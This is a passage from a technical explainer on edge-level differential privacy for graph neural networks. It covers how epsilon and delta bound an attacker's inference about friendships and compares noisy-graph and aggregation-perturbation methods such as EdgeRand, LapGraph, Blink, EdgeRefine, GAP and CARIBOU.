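A company could truthfully state that at epsilon = 4, nobody can become more than 5.2% sure that two randomly chosen people are friends. This sounds reassuring mainly because the network is sparse. The output may have multiplied the odds of a friendship by 54.6, and they are still low only because they started very low.

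Attackers usually care about specific pairs, such as a journalist and a suspected source or an employee and a recruiter at a rival firm, rather than random ones. If an attacker already thinks such a link is 20% likely, the released output can raise that estimate to at most 65% at epsilon = 2 and 93% at epsilon = 4. A sparse network doesn't lower these limits, because they depend on the attacker's initial estimate for that pair.

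An attacker can also raise the starting probability without using any of the privacy budget, because features such as age and school may be public under edge-level privacy. Suppose half of all friendships in the example network are between people who share a school and a year of birth, but only 1% of all pairs share both. Then 25,000 of about 500,000 such pairs are friends, which gives a starting probability of 5%. For a pair in that group, epsilon = 4 allows the attacker's probability to rise to 74%, compared with 5.2% for a random pair in the network.

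The final probability is not a good measure of the leak by itself either. If an attacker goes from 94% to 95%, the release revealed almost nothing. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) cites McClure and Reiter for this point and argues that the change from the starting probability is what matters. Some critics of differential privacy, quoted by Kazan and colleagues, object that ratios mislead as well, because people worry about small increases when the risk is already high and may not mind a large relative increase when it stays low. Ana would need the starting and final probabilities, both for an attacker who knows nothing about her and for one who already suspects something.

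### What delta adds

When delta is 0, the limits in the table hold for every output. A positive delta allows rare outputs that break them. It is tempting to read epsilon = 1 with delta = 0.000001 as "epsilon is 1, except with a probability of one in a million". Kazan and colleagues point out that this is wrong, but they prove something close to it. For any failure rate $\delta'$ larger than $\delta$, the limits hold with probability at least $1-\delta'$ if epsilon is replaced by

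$$\varepsilon'=\ln\frac{\delta' e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{\delta'-\delta}.$$

With a failure rate of 0.01, the new epsilon is 1.0001, so the table barely changes. The new epsilon rises to 1.14 with a failure rate of 0.00001 and to 1.86 with 0.000002.

A 1% failure rate may be fine for one friendship, but across the network's 50,000 friendships, the limits could fail for 500 on average. To keep that average below one, the failure rate has to be below one over the number of edges. It also has to be larger than delta, so delta must be smaller still, which is the reason for the standard advice in the first section. With delta = 0.000001 and a failure rate of 0.00001, the limits fail for at most half a friendship on average, and an attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach 76% instead of 73%.

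If the false-positive rate is 0, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ δ, so delta is the largest possible chance of detecting a link with no risk of a false alarm. The mechanism from the first section that prints each friendship with a small probability allows such detection, but Gaussian noise does not, because any output that is possible with the friendship is also possible without it. Both mechanisms can have the same (epsilon, delta). *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) makes the same criticism, that a single pair with a positive delta cannot rule out a catastrophic failure.

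A paper can report a smaller epsilon for the same noise and the same protection by choosing a larger delta. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.35 and a sensitivity of 1, the Rényi formula gives an epsilon of 0.91 at delta = 0.00001, 1.00 at delta = 0.000001 and 1.29 at delta = 0.0000000001.

### Reporting the risk of attack

The US Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data. Under the odds formula, an attacker's confidence could rise from 0.1% to 99.9997% with that epsilon. An epsilon this large therefore gives almost no information about the protection, and the mechanism may protect people far better than the number suggests. For this reason, several recent papers propose reporting, or even setting, the risk of attack directly.

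One approach starts with the beliefs an organisation is willing to allow. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, have the organisation decide how much final risk it accepts at each level of starting risk, which determines a unique epsilon. For a link, the odds formula gives

$$\varepsilon=\ln\frac{\text{highest acceptable odds after}}{\text{odds before}} .$$

If the company accepts a rise from 0.1% to 1% for strangers, this gives an epsilon of 2.31. If it accepts a rise from 50% to 75% for suspected friends, this gives 1.10, and the company has to use the smaller number. Pathiraja and Reiter instead set the tolerable increase in odds. In their illustration, the organisation accepts up to a tenfold increase for attackers who initially think the secret is much less likely for people in the data than for others, at most a doubling for those who see no difference, and up to a fivefold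 increase for those who are already convinced. For a single link, doubling the odds corresponds to an epsilon of 0.69.

Kazan and colleagues extend the approach to a positive delta. In their example, a government agency publishes monthly statistics about who uses a secure database, and wants a 99% probability that nobody's belief about any person rises by more than 20 percentage points over the year. This goal gives a total epsilon of 0.81. With the best available composition rule, each month can have an epsilon of about 0.135. The earlier method, which requires a delta of 0 and simply adds the monthly epsilons, allows only 0.068 per month, though the two methods make different assumptions about the attacker.

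Another approach sets the noise from a limit on tests. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the usual practice as choosing an epsilon, often between 2 and 10, and a small delta, and only then working out what an attacker could do. The paper shows that this detour adds more noise than the attack limit requires. For Gaussian noise with a sensitivity of 1, the best possible test has

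$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+1/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the company wants no test with a 5% false-positive rate to detect a friendship more than 13.6% of the time. This is the limit that epsilon = 1 gives, and with delta = 0.000001 the Rényi formula requires a standard deviation of 5.35. At that noise level the best test detects only 7.2%, so the company has added more than it needed. The formula above shows that a standard deviation of 1.83 is enough, about a third as much noise.

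Using less noise weakens protection at the low false-positive rates that matter for sparse graphs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker would wrongly flag about 2.5 million pairs in the example network, so a serious attacker would use a much stricter test. At a false-positive rate of 0.00001, the smaller noise allows a true-positive rate of 0.0001, which is ten times as high, whereas epsilon = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.72 times the false-positive rate, plus delta. The attacker would then flag about 500 pairs of strangers and 5 pairs of friends. Precision is still only 1%, but anyone who sets noise this way for a graph should choose a false-positive rate near or below the graph's density and check several rates.

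*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* compares ways to report a privacy guarantee. The complete curve of true-positive against false-positive rates gives all the information, but guidance from the US standards agency NIST notes that readers find a curve harder to interpret and compare than a number. Reporting the limit on the true-positive rate at a few fixed false-positive rates is simpler. Gomez and co-authors propose a single number, μ, which for Gaussian noise is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation. Readers can calculate the whole curve from μ.

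In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study on designing a privacy label, experts named nine kinds of information they want for context, including the parameters, the protected unit, the mechanism, who holds the raw data, the results of empirical privacy tests and an interpretation of the guarantee. For the example network at epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.000001, the interpretation could read: "This guarantee covers one friendship at a time. Someone who knows nothing about you and a particular person could raise their estimate of the chance that you are friends from 0.1% to 0.27%. Someone who starts at 50% could reach about 73%. In very rare cases, either could learn more."

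## Adding noise to the graph before training

The simplest way to train a GNN with edge-level privacy is to make one noisy copy of the graph and never use the true graph again. *LinkTeller* describes this approach for a company that holds the links. The company perturbs the adjacency matrix, then uses the noisy matrix both to train an ordinary GNN and to make predictions. Training and prediction are post-processing, so the epsilon of the noisy copy also covers the trained weights and any number of predictions, which solves the problem of inference privacy. If the company later makes predictions for another city, it perturbs that city's network too. The two networks have no edges in common, so by parallel composition the total epsilon stays the same.

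Each row of the noisy matrix has to describe the same person as before, or the features and labels would no longer match the links. *LinkTeller* notes that this rules out much earlier work on synthetic graphs, which reproduces statistics such as the distribution of friend counts but does not preserve which person each row describes.

The difficulty is the amount of noise it takes to hide every possible friendship in one copy.

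### EdgeRand: flipping entries at random

EdgeRand applies randomised response to every pair. The *LinkTeller* team adapted it from work by Mülle and colleagues on clustering. It selects each pair with probability s and replaces that pair's entry with the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the replaced entries keep their old value by luck, so the chance of a flip is s/2. Setting s to $2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ gives the usual flip probability for randomised response,

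$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The method must draw one random result for each pair of nodes and copy it into both of the pair's cells in the adjacency matrix. Drawing separately for each cell would produce two independent reports on every friendship and double epsilon.

At epsilon = 1, q is 26.9%. Of the 50,000 true friendships, about 36,600 survive. But 26.9% of the 49,945,000 unconnected pairs also flip, which adds about 13.4 million false friendships. The average person now appears to have 2,694 friends, of whom about seven are real. When a GNN averages the features of each person's apparent friends, the result for everyone is close to the average for the whole network.

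At epsilon = 4, the noisy graph has about 900,000 false edges and 49,100 true ones. At epsilon = 7, it has about 45,500 false edges and 49,950 true ones, so just over half of its edges are true.

Of the edges in the noisy graph, 0.27% are real at epsilon = 1, 5.2% at epsilon = 4 and 52% at epsilon = 7. These percentages match those in the previous section's table for an attacker who starts with a 0.1% probability that an edge exists, because a reported edge is the same evidence for the GNN as for the attacker. Only information from outside the pair's own entry can raise them at a given epsilon, and most of the repairs below are attempts to find some.

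The false edges also take up memory. *LinkTeller* warns that when epsilon is small, this alone can make training on a large graph fail.

### LapGraph: keeping only the largest entries

LapGraph, which the same team proposed, keeps the noisy graph about as sparse as the original in three steps:

1. Spend a small part of epsilon on a noisy count of the edges, T.
2. Spend the rest on Laplace noise, which is added to every entry of the matrix.
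3. Keep the T largest entries as edges and discard everything else.

The edge count needs only a small share of epsilon because one friendship changes it by only 1. If the total epsilon is 1 and 1% of it is used for the count, the Laplace noise has a scale of 100 and a standard deviation of about 141, compared with a true count of 50,000.

The entries are much less accurate. The remaining epsilon of 0.99 gives each entry noise of scale 1.01, and an entry must exceed about 6.3 to rank among the largest 50,000. A friendship starts at 1 and a non-friendship at 0, so a friendship is 2.7 times as likely to exceed that threshold. But there are 999 times as many non-friendships, so only about 134 of the 50,000 edges that LapGraph keeps are real.

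The table gives expected numbers for both methods, with LapGraph always spending 1% of epsilon on the count.

| Epsilon | EdgeRand, real edges | EdgeRand, false edges | EdgeRand, apparent friends per person | LapGraph, real edges | LapGraph, false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,600 | 13,400,000 | 2,694 | 134 | 49,866 |
| 4 | 49,100 | 900,000 | 189 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| 7 | 49,950 | 45,500 | 19 | 25,300 | 24,700 |

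LapGraph solves the memory problem, but it is no better at finding the real friendships. A random 50,000 of EdgeRand's edges at epsilon = 1 would include about 136 real ones, practically the same number as LapGraph keeps. *PrivGraph* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes Top-m Filter, a nearly identical earlier method, for also keeping few true edges when epsilon is small and for getting worse as the number of nodes grows.

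### Getting the number of friends right

Hidano and Murakami (2022), in *Degree-Preserving Randomized Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy*, repair only the number of friends each person appears to have. Their setting is local. Ana's phone first adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon_1$ to her number of friends, which gives a private estimate $d^*$. It then applies randomised response with budget $\varepsilon_2$ to her row of the matrix. Finally, it keeps each reported friend with probability

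$$\frac{d^*}{d^*(2p-1) + (n-1)(1-p)},$$

where n is the number of people and p is the chance that randomised response leaves an entry unchanged. The denominator is the number of friends that randomised response would report on average if Ana had $d^*$ friends, so the final list has about $d^*$ names. The total epsilon for her report is $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

With a total epsilon of 1, the paper's rule gives 0.1 to the number of friends and 0.9 to the list. If Ana has 10 friends and the noise added to that number happens to be zero, randomised response produces about 2,894 names and the phone keeps each with a probability of 0.35%. Her final list has 10 names on average, of which an average of 0.025 are real friends, or one for every 40 people like Ana. The noise on her number of friends has a standard deviation of 14, and about 18% of people with 10 friends get a negative estimate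 and send an empty list.

This can still be good enough for classifying whole graphs whose nodes have no features, such as online discussion threads, which is the task Hidano and Murakami studied. A GNN often gives every node in such a graph the same constant feature, so summing over a node's neighbours just counts them, and the distribution of these counts differs between types of graph. Predicting whether Ana will cancel her subscription is different because the model needs data on who her friends are.

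The method also saves memory. For Orkut, a social network with three million users, Hidano and Murakami estimate that the noisy graph takes 1 TB under plain randomised response and about 30 MB under their method. The method also helps when some users make their friend lists public, because private users' many false links no longer swamp the public users' real ones.

### Blink: estimating the probability of each link

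In *Blink* (Zhu, Tan and Xiao, 2023), each person also sends a noisy friend count and a noisy friend list, but the server uses both to estimate how likely each pair is to be friends.

The server starts with the numbers of friends. It assumes that each person i has a sociability parameter $\beta_i$ and that persons i and j are friends with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i+\beta_j}}{1+e^{\beta_i+\beta_j}} .$$

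It picks the parameters that best fit the noisy numbers and uses them to give each pair a starting probability. It then updates this probability by Bayes' rule, using both people's reports. If each list has a budget of $\varepsilon_a$, two reports of "yes" multiply the odds by $e^{2\varepsilon_a}$, two reports of "no" divide them by the same factor, and conflicting reports leave them unchanged.

Suppose each report has a total epsilon of 1, with 0.1 for the number of friends and 0.9 for the list. If Ana and Ben have 10 friends each, the starting probability that they are friends is about 0.1%, and it rises to only 0.6% if both reports are "yes". If they have 300 friends each, it rises from about 47% to about 84%. The extra information mostly helps find links between people with very many friends.

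Zhu and colleagues offer three ways to turn the probabilities into a graph. Blink-Hard keeps only pairs with a probability above 50%. Blink-Soft keeps all pairs and uses the probabilities as edge weights. Blink-Hybrid adds up the probabilities to estimate the number of edges, keeps that many of the most likely pairs, and uses their probabilities as weights. This estimate comes from data that is already privatized, so it needs no further privacy budget.

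For two people with 10 friends each, Blink-Hard can't keep the link between them until epsilon exceeds about 3.8 per report, even if both reports are "yes". Below that, it returns an almost empty graph. In *EdgeRefine*'s tests on DBLP, a graph of 4,057 nodes, Blink-Hard kept on the order of one in ten million pairs at the lowest epsilon, or about one edge in the whole graph. Accuracy was higher with this almost empty graph than at larger epsilons, where Blink-Hard kept many more edges.

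Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total error of the estimated matrix, $2\lVert A\rVert + n/(2\varepsilon_d)$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the number of ones in the true matrix and $\varepsilon_d$ is the budget for the number of friends. For the example network with $\varepsilon_d = 0.1$, the bound is 250,000, whereas plain randomised response at epsilon = 1 has an expected error of about 27 million. But a matrix of zeros has an error of 100,000, so the bound doesn't show that Blink is better than having no edges. Zhu and colleagues note that their theorems don't establish how well a GNN will perform, and they rely on experiments for that.

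In both Blink and the method of Hidano and Murakami, epsilon applies to a single report, and two people report on each friendship. A fair comparison with LapGraph at epsilon = 2 therefore uses Blink at epsilon = 1.

### Adding noise to larger structures

Another approach adds noise to a few summaries of the graph instead of to 50 million pairs. PrivGraph divides the nodes into communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few between them. Ordinary methods for finding communities aren't private, so Yuan and colleagues form rough communities and then adjust them, both under differential privacy. PrivGraph then counts each node's links within its community and the links between each pair of communities, adds noise to both sets of counts, and builds a new graph to match the noisy counts.

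For example, suppose the network consists of 100 communities of 100 people, and half of all friendships are within communities. Then the 495,000 pairs within communities contain 25,000 friendships, a density of 5%. If the company learned the communities and these totals accurately, and then placed edges at random to match them, about 1,275 of the 50,000 edges would match real friendships. LapGraph recovers 134 real edges at epsilon = 1. The totals need little noise because a single friendship changes them by at most 1. However, the example assumes that the private search finds the right communities, which is the hard part.

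The share of real edges here is about 2.5%, above the limit of 0.27% that the previous section gave for epsilon = 1. It can exceed that limit because the limit assumes that links are independent, and in a network with communities, other people's friendships are evidence about Ana's. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that edge-level privacy may be insufficient for friendship graphs, and suggest protecting k edges at a time. They evaluated PrivGraph on graph statistics and on choosing influential people to spread a message, but not on training GNNs.

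Eclipse instead summarizes the graph with a low-rank approximation of its adjacency matrix and adds Laplace noise to the singular values, according to *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025). A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by its singular value. The low-rank approximation keeps only the patterns with the largest singular values, which preserves broad structure, such as communities, and drops most detail about single links.

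Protecting the weights takes little noise. By a standard result in matrix analysis, adding one undirected edge changes the singular values by at most 2 in total, however many the method keeps, so Laplace noise of scale 2/epsilon is enough. If the friendships in the example network were random, the largest singular value would be about 11, and at epsilon = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8.

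The patterns also come from the true graph, and noise on the weights doesn't protect them. In a graph of three people whose only edge connects Ben and Cleo, the patterns with non-zero weight involve only Ben and Cleo. Anyone who sees these patterns knows that the two are linked, however noisy the weights are. A privacy proof for this kind of method therefore has to cover the patterns as well as the weights.

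### EdgeRefine: ranking pairs by shared neighbours

*EdgeRefine* uses shared neighbours to estimate how likely each pair of nodes is to be linked. A client that holds the whole graph applies randomised response once per pair and sends the result to a server. For each pair, the server calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neighbours the two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. It then groups pairs with similar Jaccard values into bins and uses the share of connected pairs in each bin as the estimated link probability for every pair in that bin.

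The server then keeps K edges, where K is a fraction k of the original number of edges. It takes a share $\rho = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of them from the pairs connected in the noisy graph and the rest from the unconnected pairs, choosing those with the highest estimated probability in each group. For the example network at epsilon = 1 and the default k of 0.01, K is 500, with 365 edges from the first group and 135 from the second.

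The paper calls $\rho$ the theoretical ratio of true edges, but its value of 73% is the chance that a true edge survives randomised response. An edge in the noisy graph has a 0.27% chance of being in the original graph.

How much Jaccard similarity helps depends heavily on epsilon. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 friends each and share five of them. At epsilon = 1, those five raise the number of friends they appear to share in the noisy graph by about one, from 726 to 727, while chance moves it by about 26 in either direction. At epsilon = 4, the number rises from 3.6 to 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 for unrelated pairs, so the increase stands out from the noise, although among 50 million pairs many unrelated ones will score as high. Randomised response flips more than a quarter of all entries at epsilon = 1, whereas the paper argues that Jaccard similarity is robust because flipping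 a single edge changes it very little.

The default setting keeps very few edges. DBLP has 3,528 edges, so it keeps K = 35, and at most 70 of the 4,057 nodes have any neighbours in the graph the GNN uses. On the citation graph Cora, K is 52 for 2,708 nodes. A GNN on such a graph is nearly the same as a model that uses only node features. This would explain why accuracy barely changes between epsilon = 0.5 and epsilon = 9, although the paper attributes this stability to the method's resilience to noise.

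### Statistics that nobody paid for

A number calculated from the true graph needs its own noise and its own share of epsilon, even if the method uses it only to clean up a noisy graph. This is easy to forget for numbers that seem harmless, such as the total edge count.

*EdgeRefine* spends its entire epsilon on randomised response. The server then calculates K from the original edge count, which the pseudocode obtains by summing the true adjacency matrix without adding noise. The paper's theoretical appendix appeals to post-processing, which doesn't apply to a number computed from the true graph.

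As written, the method doesn't satisfy edge-level differential privacy for any finite epsilon, even with any delta below 1. With 50,000 friendships and k = 0.01, it outputs a graph with exactly 500 edges. Without Ana and Ben's friendship there are 49,999, and the method rounds 499.99 down to 499 edges. Removing that one friendship therefore changes the probability of a 500-edge output from 1 to 0.

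The practical leak is small. The output reveals only that the network has between 50,000 and 50,099 friendships, and an attacker would need to know nearly all of them to learn anything about Ana and Ben. But the paper claims a formal guarantee, and there are several easy ways to restore it:

- Add noise to the count. *Optimal Bounds on Private Graph Approximation* (2023) adds Laplace noise of scale 1/epsilon and then a margin of ln(1/β)/epsilon, so that the result is rarely below the true count. With an epsilon of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 and the margin is 46. K would still be about 500.
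- Estimate the count from the noisy graph. The server knows the flip probability q, so it can subtract the expected number of false edges and rescale. This costs no budget. At epsilon = 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 6,800, which changes K by about 68.
- Choose K in advance, without looking at the graph.

A second problem is that the *EdgeRefine* pseudocode uses the symbol for the true matrix in the steps that estimate probabilities and divide pairs into connected and unconnected, where the text describes the noisy matrix. If the code divided the pairs using the true matrix, about 73% of the published edges at epsilon = 1 would be real friendships, a serious leak.

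The reported results suggest that the experiments used the noisy matrix to estimate the probabilities. On Cora at epsilon = 0.5, the average error of the estimated probabilities is 0.378, almost exactly the flip probability, as would happen if the server estimated how often a pair appears connected in the noisy graph. The estimates are therefore far too high, since only 0.14% of pairs in Cora are connected. The error doesn't show which matrix the code used to divide the pairs, so anyone reusing the method should check this in the published code.

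Other work handles such numbers correctly. Hidano and Murakami explain that their method can't use Ana's true number of friends to thin out her list, because that number depends on her friendships, so they spend part of the privacy budget on a noisy one. *LDPGraph* (2026), a method for generating synthetic graphs, collects noisy friend counts, noisy lists and noisy triangle counts from each user, and reports the sum of the three epsilons as its total. *EdgeRefine* lists the extra budget that Blink spends on friend counts as a drawback, but its own edge count would also have needed some of the budget.

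*LinkTeller* specifies that LapGraph uses a noisy edge count to decide how many entries to keep, but Zhu and colleagues describe the method as keeping as many entries as there are true edges. An implementation based on that description would have no valid privacy guarantee.

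## Adding noise to the sums over neighbours

A noisy copy of the graph has to hide each of the 49,995,000 possible friendships separately. A GNN uses the edges only to add up vectors over each person's friends, so the noise can go into those sums instead. Sajadmanesh and colleagues call this aggregation perturbation, and most later work builds on their method, GAP. With 16 numbers per person, GAP adds noise to 160,000 numbers each time it sums over the example network.

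### GAP in three stages

In an ordinary GNN, summing and learning alternate. GAP separates them:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, learns to predict labels from each person's own features. It uses no edges. GAP keeps the 16 numbers that the trained encoder computes for each person.
2. GAP scales each person's vector to length 1. Then it repeats three steps K times: add up the vectors of each person's neighbours, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every sum, and scale the results to length 1 again. It stores the vectors from every round.
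3. A classifier learns to predict labels from the stored vectors and the encoder's output.

Only the second stage reads edges. Round k is

$$\tilde X^{(k)} = A^{\top} \check X^{(k-1)} + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \check X^{(k)}_v = \tilde X^{(k)}_v \,/\, \lVert \tilde X^{(k)}_v \rVert ,$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $\check X_v$ is the scaled vector of person $v$.

The scaling limits how much one edge can change the sums. Suppose for now that edges have a direction. If Ben's vector has length 1, removing the edge from Ben to Cleo changes Cleo's sum by a distance of 1 and changes nobody else's sum, so the sensitivity is 1 however many friends Cleo has. An average would be harder to protect because it also depends on the number of friends, which is private and would need its own share of epsilon.

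### Why training steps and predictions cost nothing

In an ordinary GNN, one friendship affects more people with every layer. GAP avoids this growth by adding noise after every round. For the proof, we can assume the noisy vectors from round 1 are already public. Given those vectors, the Ben–Cleo edge changes only Cleo's sum in round 2, again by at most 1. Its other effects on round 2 pass through the output of round 1, so they are post-processing.

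GAP therefore makes K Gaussian releases with sensitivity 1, for a total Rényi loss of $K\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$. Converting this to an ordinary guarantee at the best order α gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

The number of training steps doesn't appear in the formula because GAP freezes the encoder before computing the first sum. If GAP trained its encoder and classifier together, the vectors would change at every step, and each step would need new sums with new noise. With K = 2 and 100 steps, that would make 200 releases instead of two, and σ would have to be ten times as large for the same epsilon. The drawback of freezing the encoder is that it never learns which features would be most useful to add up over friends.

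Predictions also don't increase epsilon, because the classifier uses only Ana's stored vectors, not her friendships. For another city, the company runs the frozen encoder and K new noisy rounds on that city's network, and epsilon stays the same by parallel composition.

### How much noise this takes

With K = 2 and delta = 0.000001, the formula requires a σ of about 2.0 for epsilon = 4 and about 7.6 for epsilon = 1. The formula somewhat overstates the noise needed, since an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a σ of about 6.0 at epsilon = 1. Sajadmanesh and colleagues set the noise numerically in their experiments.

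If noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of 16 numbers, the noise vector has a typical length of 4σ, which is 8 at epsilon = 4 and 30 at epsilon = 1. A sum over 10 neighbours has a length of 10 if all their vectors point the same way, and about 3 if they point in random directions. At epsilon = 1, the noise is therefore typically at least three times as long as the sum.

The noise gets longer as the number of dimensions grows. The Facebook graph in the GAP experiments has 501 features per student, and without an encoder to shrink them to 16, the noise at epsilon = 1 would have a length of about 170. The graph has about 80 edges per student, so the sum over an average student's neighbours has a length of at most about 80. Sajadmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that GAP performs worse on graphs with few edges per node, and argue that this is unavoidable because one edge matters more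 to a node that has few.

### A friendship changes two sums

The sensitivity of 1 holds for a directed edge. If Ben and Cleo's friendship ends, Ben's vector leaves Cleo's sum and Cleo's vector leaves Ben's. Each sum changes by at most 1, so the combined distance is at most √(1² + 1²) = √2, and σ has to grow by the same factor. *PriDyG* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) makes this correction when it adapts GAP to undirected graphs. Without it, the guarantee for a friendship is weaker than the one reported for a directed edge. A reported epsilon of 1 becomes 1.42 per friendship, and a reported 4 becomes 5.8.

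The table uses the corrected noise. Its last four rows show how closely a stored vector's direction matches that of the true sum, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), in the best case, where everyone's vectors agree.

| | Epsilon = 4 | Epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ for one directed edge | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| σ for one friendship | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Typical length of the noise on one sum | 11 | 43 |
| Alignment after round 1, 10 friends each | 0.66 | 0.23 |
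| Alignment after round 2, 10 friends each | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Alignment after round 1, 80 friends each | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Alignment after round 2, 80 friends each | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Summing over neighbours cancels part of the noise from the previous round, which Sajadmanesh and colleagues count as an advantage of repeating the rounds. This keeps the second round almost as good as the first for someone with 80 friends, but for someone with 10 friends at epsilon = 1, the second round is almost entirely noise.

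One round of GAP adds moderately less noise than EdgeRand, which flips entries of the adjacency matrix, and the difference grows with the network. At epsilon = 1, EdgeRand gives each person about seven real friends and 2,687 false ones. If strangers' vectors point in random directions, the false friends add noise with a length of about 52 to a true sum of at most 7.3. GAP at the same epsilon adds noise with a length of about 30 to a true sum of at most 10. With a million people who have 10 friends each, EdgeRand's noise would have a length of about 520. GAP's would be about 35, slightly more than before because a larger network needs a smaller delta.

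### All of one person's links

Dana has 20 friends. Removing all 20 friendships takes one vector of length 1 out of each friend's sum and 20 such vectors out of Dana's own. In each round, this changes the sums by a combined distance of at most √(20 + 20²) = √420, or about 20.5. With K = 2 and the σ of 10.7 that gives epsilon = 1 for one friendship, epsilon for all 20 is about 18. This is only slightly below the 20 that group privacy gives, but delta stays at 0.000001, whereas under group privacy it grew so large that the guarantee was meaningless.

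Almost all of that 18 comes from Dana's own sum. If nobody else can see anything computed from her stored vectors, the distance per round is only √20, and epsilon for her 20 friendships falls to about 3.3. This requires the company to show Dana's prediction only to Dana and to keep her out of the classifier's training data, because training on her would make the classifier's weights depend on her vectors.

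Chien and colleagues, whose privacy definition makes the same exclusion, point out that the node-level proof for GAP does not. That proof treats the whole table of stored vectors as private when one person's data change, but that person's own sum can change by up to 2D, where D is the cap on links. This problem doesn't affect the edge-level proof.

### Learning the vectors that get summed

GAP's encoder learns from features alone, and GAP does no training to improve the vectors it passes from one round to the next. ProGAP (Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, 2024) trains the model in stages to improve both the encoder and these vectors. The first stage trains a network on features alone. ProGAP then sums that network's vectors over neighbours, adds noise as GAP does, and stores the results. A second network learns from the stored sums and produces new vectors, which ProGAP sums once with noise,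 and so on. No stage reads edges while it trains, so K noisy sums cause the same privacy loss as K rounds of GAP, however long each network trains. Xia and colleagues use ProGAP as their main baseline because it is more accurate than the GAP-style model inside their own system.

The decoupled convolution of Chien and colleagues, as an earlier section explained, learns a separate vector for every person. It chooses the vectors so that the sum of a person's friends' vectors predicts that person's label. This training reads the friendships, so it needs noisy gradients, which the next section explains. The method then freezes the vectors, sums them over each person's friends once, adds Gaussian noise and stores the result. An ordinary network combines the stored sums with the features. If learning the vectors costs a Rényi loss of γ, the total for one directed edge is

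$$\gamma + \frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2},$$

so there is one noisy sum instead of K, plus the cost of learning.

The decoupled method needs less noise than GAP when a person's features are private too, but not under edge-level privacy, where the sensitivity of the sum is 1 in both methods. GAP can then compute its vectors from public features without using any of the privacy budget, while the decoupled method must use part of the budget to learn its own. It also learns them slowly when there are few labels. With 1,000 labelled people out of 10,000, about a third of the people in the example network have no labelled friend, so nothing in the data shapes their vectors.

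GAP can learn that Ana's friends are mostly in their thirties, while the decoupled model can learn that Ana is friends with Ben in particular, which helps when friends don't resemble each other. In Chien and colleagues' experiments at epsilon = 1, the decoupled model was the most accurate on the two graphs where neighbours rarely share a label, and GAP was clearly ahead on Facebook.

### Layers whose cost levels off

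GAP's noise scale σ has to grow with the square root of K, the number of aggregation rounds, so ten rounds at epsilon = 1 need a σ of 17 for a directed edge. This matters when useful information is many links away. In *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) test the extreme case with chain graphs, where only the first node of each chain has informative features and these travel one link per round. The privacy loss of their method, CARIBOU, levels off as K grows.

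Its layers are contractive, which means that a layer always brings two different inputs closer together, by at least a fixed factor C below 1. An edge shifts the vectors a little in every round. A shift from round 1 shrinks by the factor C in each later round, while every round adds fresh noise on top. Someone who sees only the final vectors therefore learns little about the early rounds. Zheng and colleagues adapt a theorem that Bok, Su and Altschuler proved for repeated noisy steps, such as those of noisy gradient descent. With sensitivity Δ, the total Rényi loss after K rounds is

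$$\rho=\frac{\alpha\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\min\left\{K,\ \frac{1-C^K}{1+C^K}\cdot\frac{1+C}{1-C}\right\}.$$

The minimum acts as an effective number of rounds:

| Rounds K | Effective rounds, C = 0.5 | Effective rounds, C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 4.89 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 9.18 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 3 | 19 |

Each CARIBOU layer computes

$$X^{(k+1)} = C\left(a\,\hat A X^{(k)} + (1-a)\,\overline{X}^{(k)}\right) + b\,X^{(0)} .$$

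Here $\hat A$ takes a weighted sum over each person and their neighbours, in which people with many links count for less. $\overline{X}$ is the average over the whole network, and the last term adds each person's original features back in. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the links matter.

The theorem has three conditions:

- Only the final vectors may leave the computation. GAP's classifier uses the vectors from every round, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.
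- Every layer from the second onwards must be contractive.
- After adding noise, the method must project the vectors onto a convex set. CARIBOU shortens vectors longer than 1 and leaves the rest alone. GAP also stretches short vectors to length 1, which can push two nearly identical vectors far apart.

Contraction shrinks the useful signal along with the trace of the edge. With C = 0.5, a difference between two people's vectors loses at least 97% of its length over five layers. With C = 0.9 it can keep up to 59%, but then the privacy loss over five rounds is almost as large as in GAP. Even so, Zheng and colleagues report higher accuracy than GAP's on most of the chains, although on the longest ones the two methods are about equally accurate when epsilon is small.

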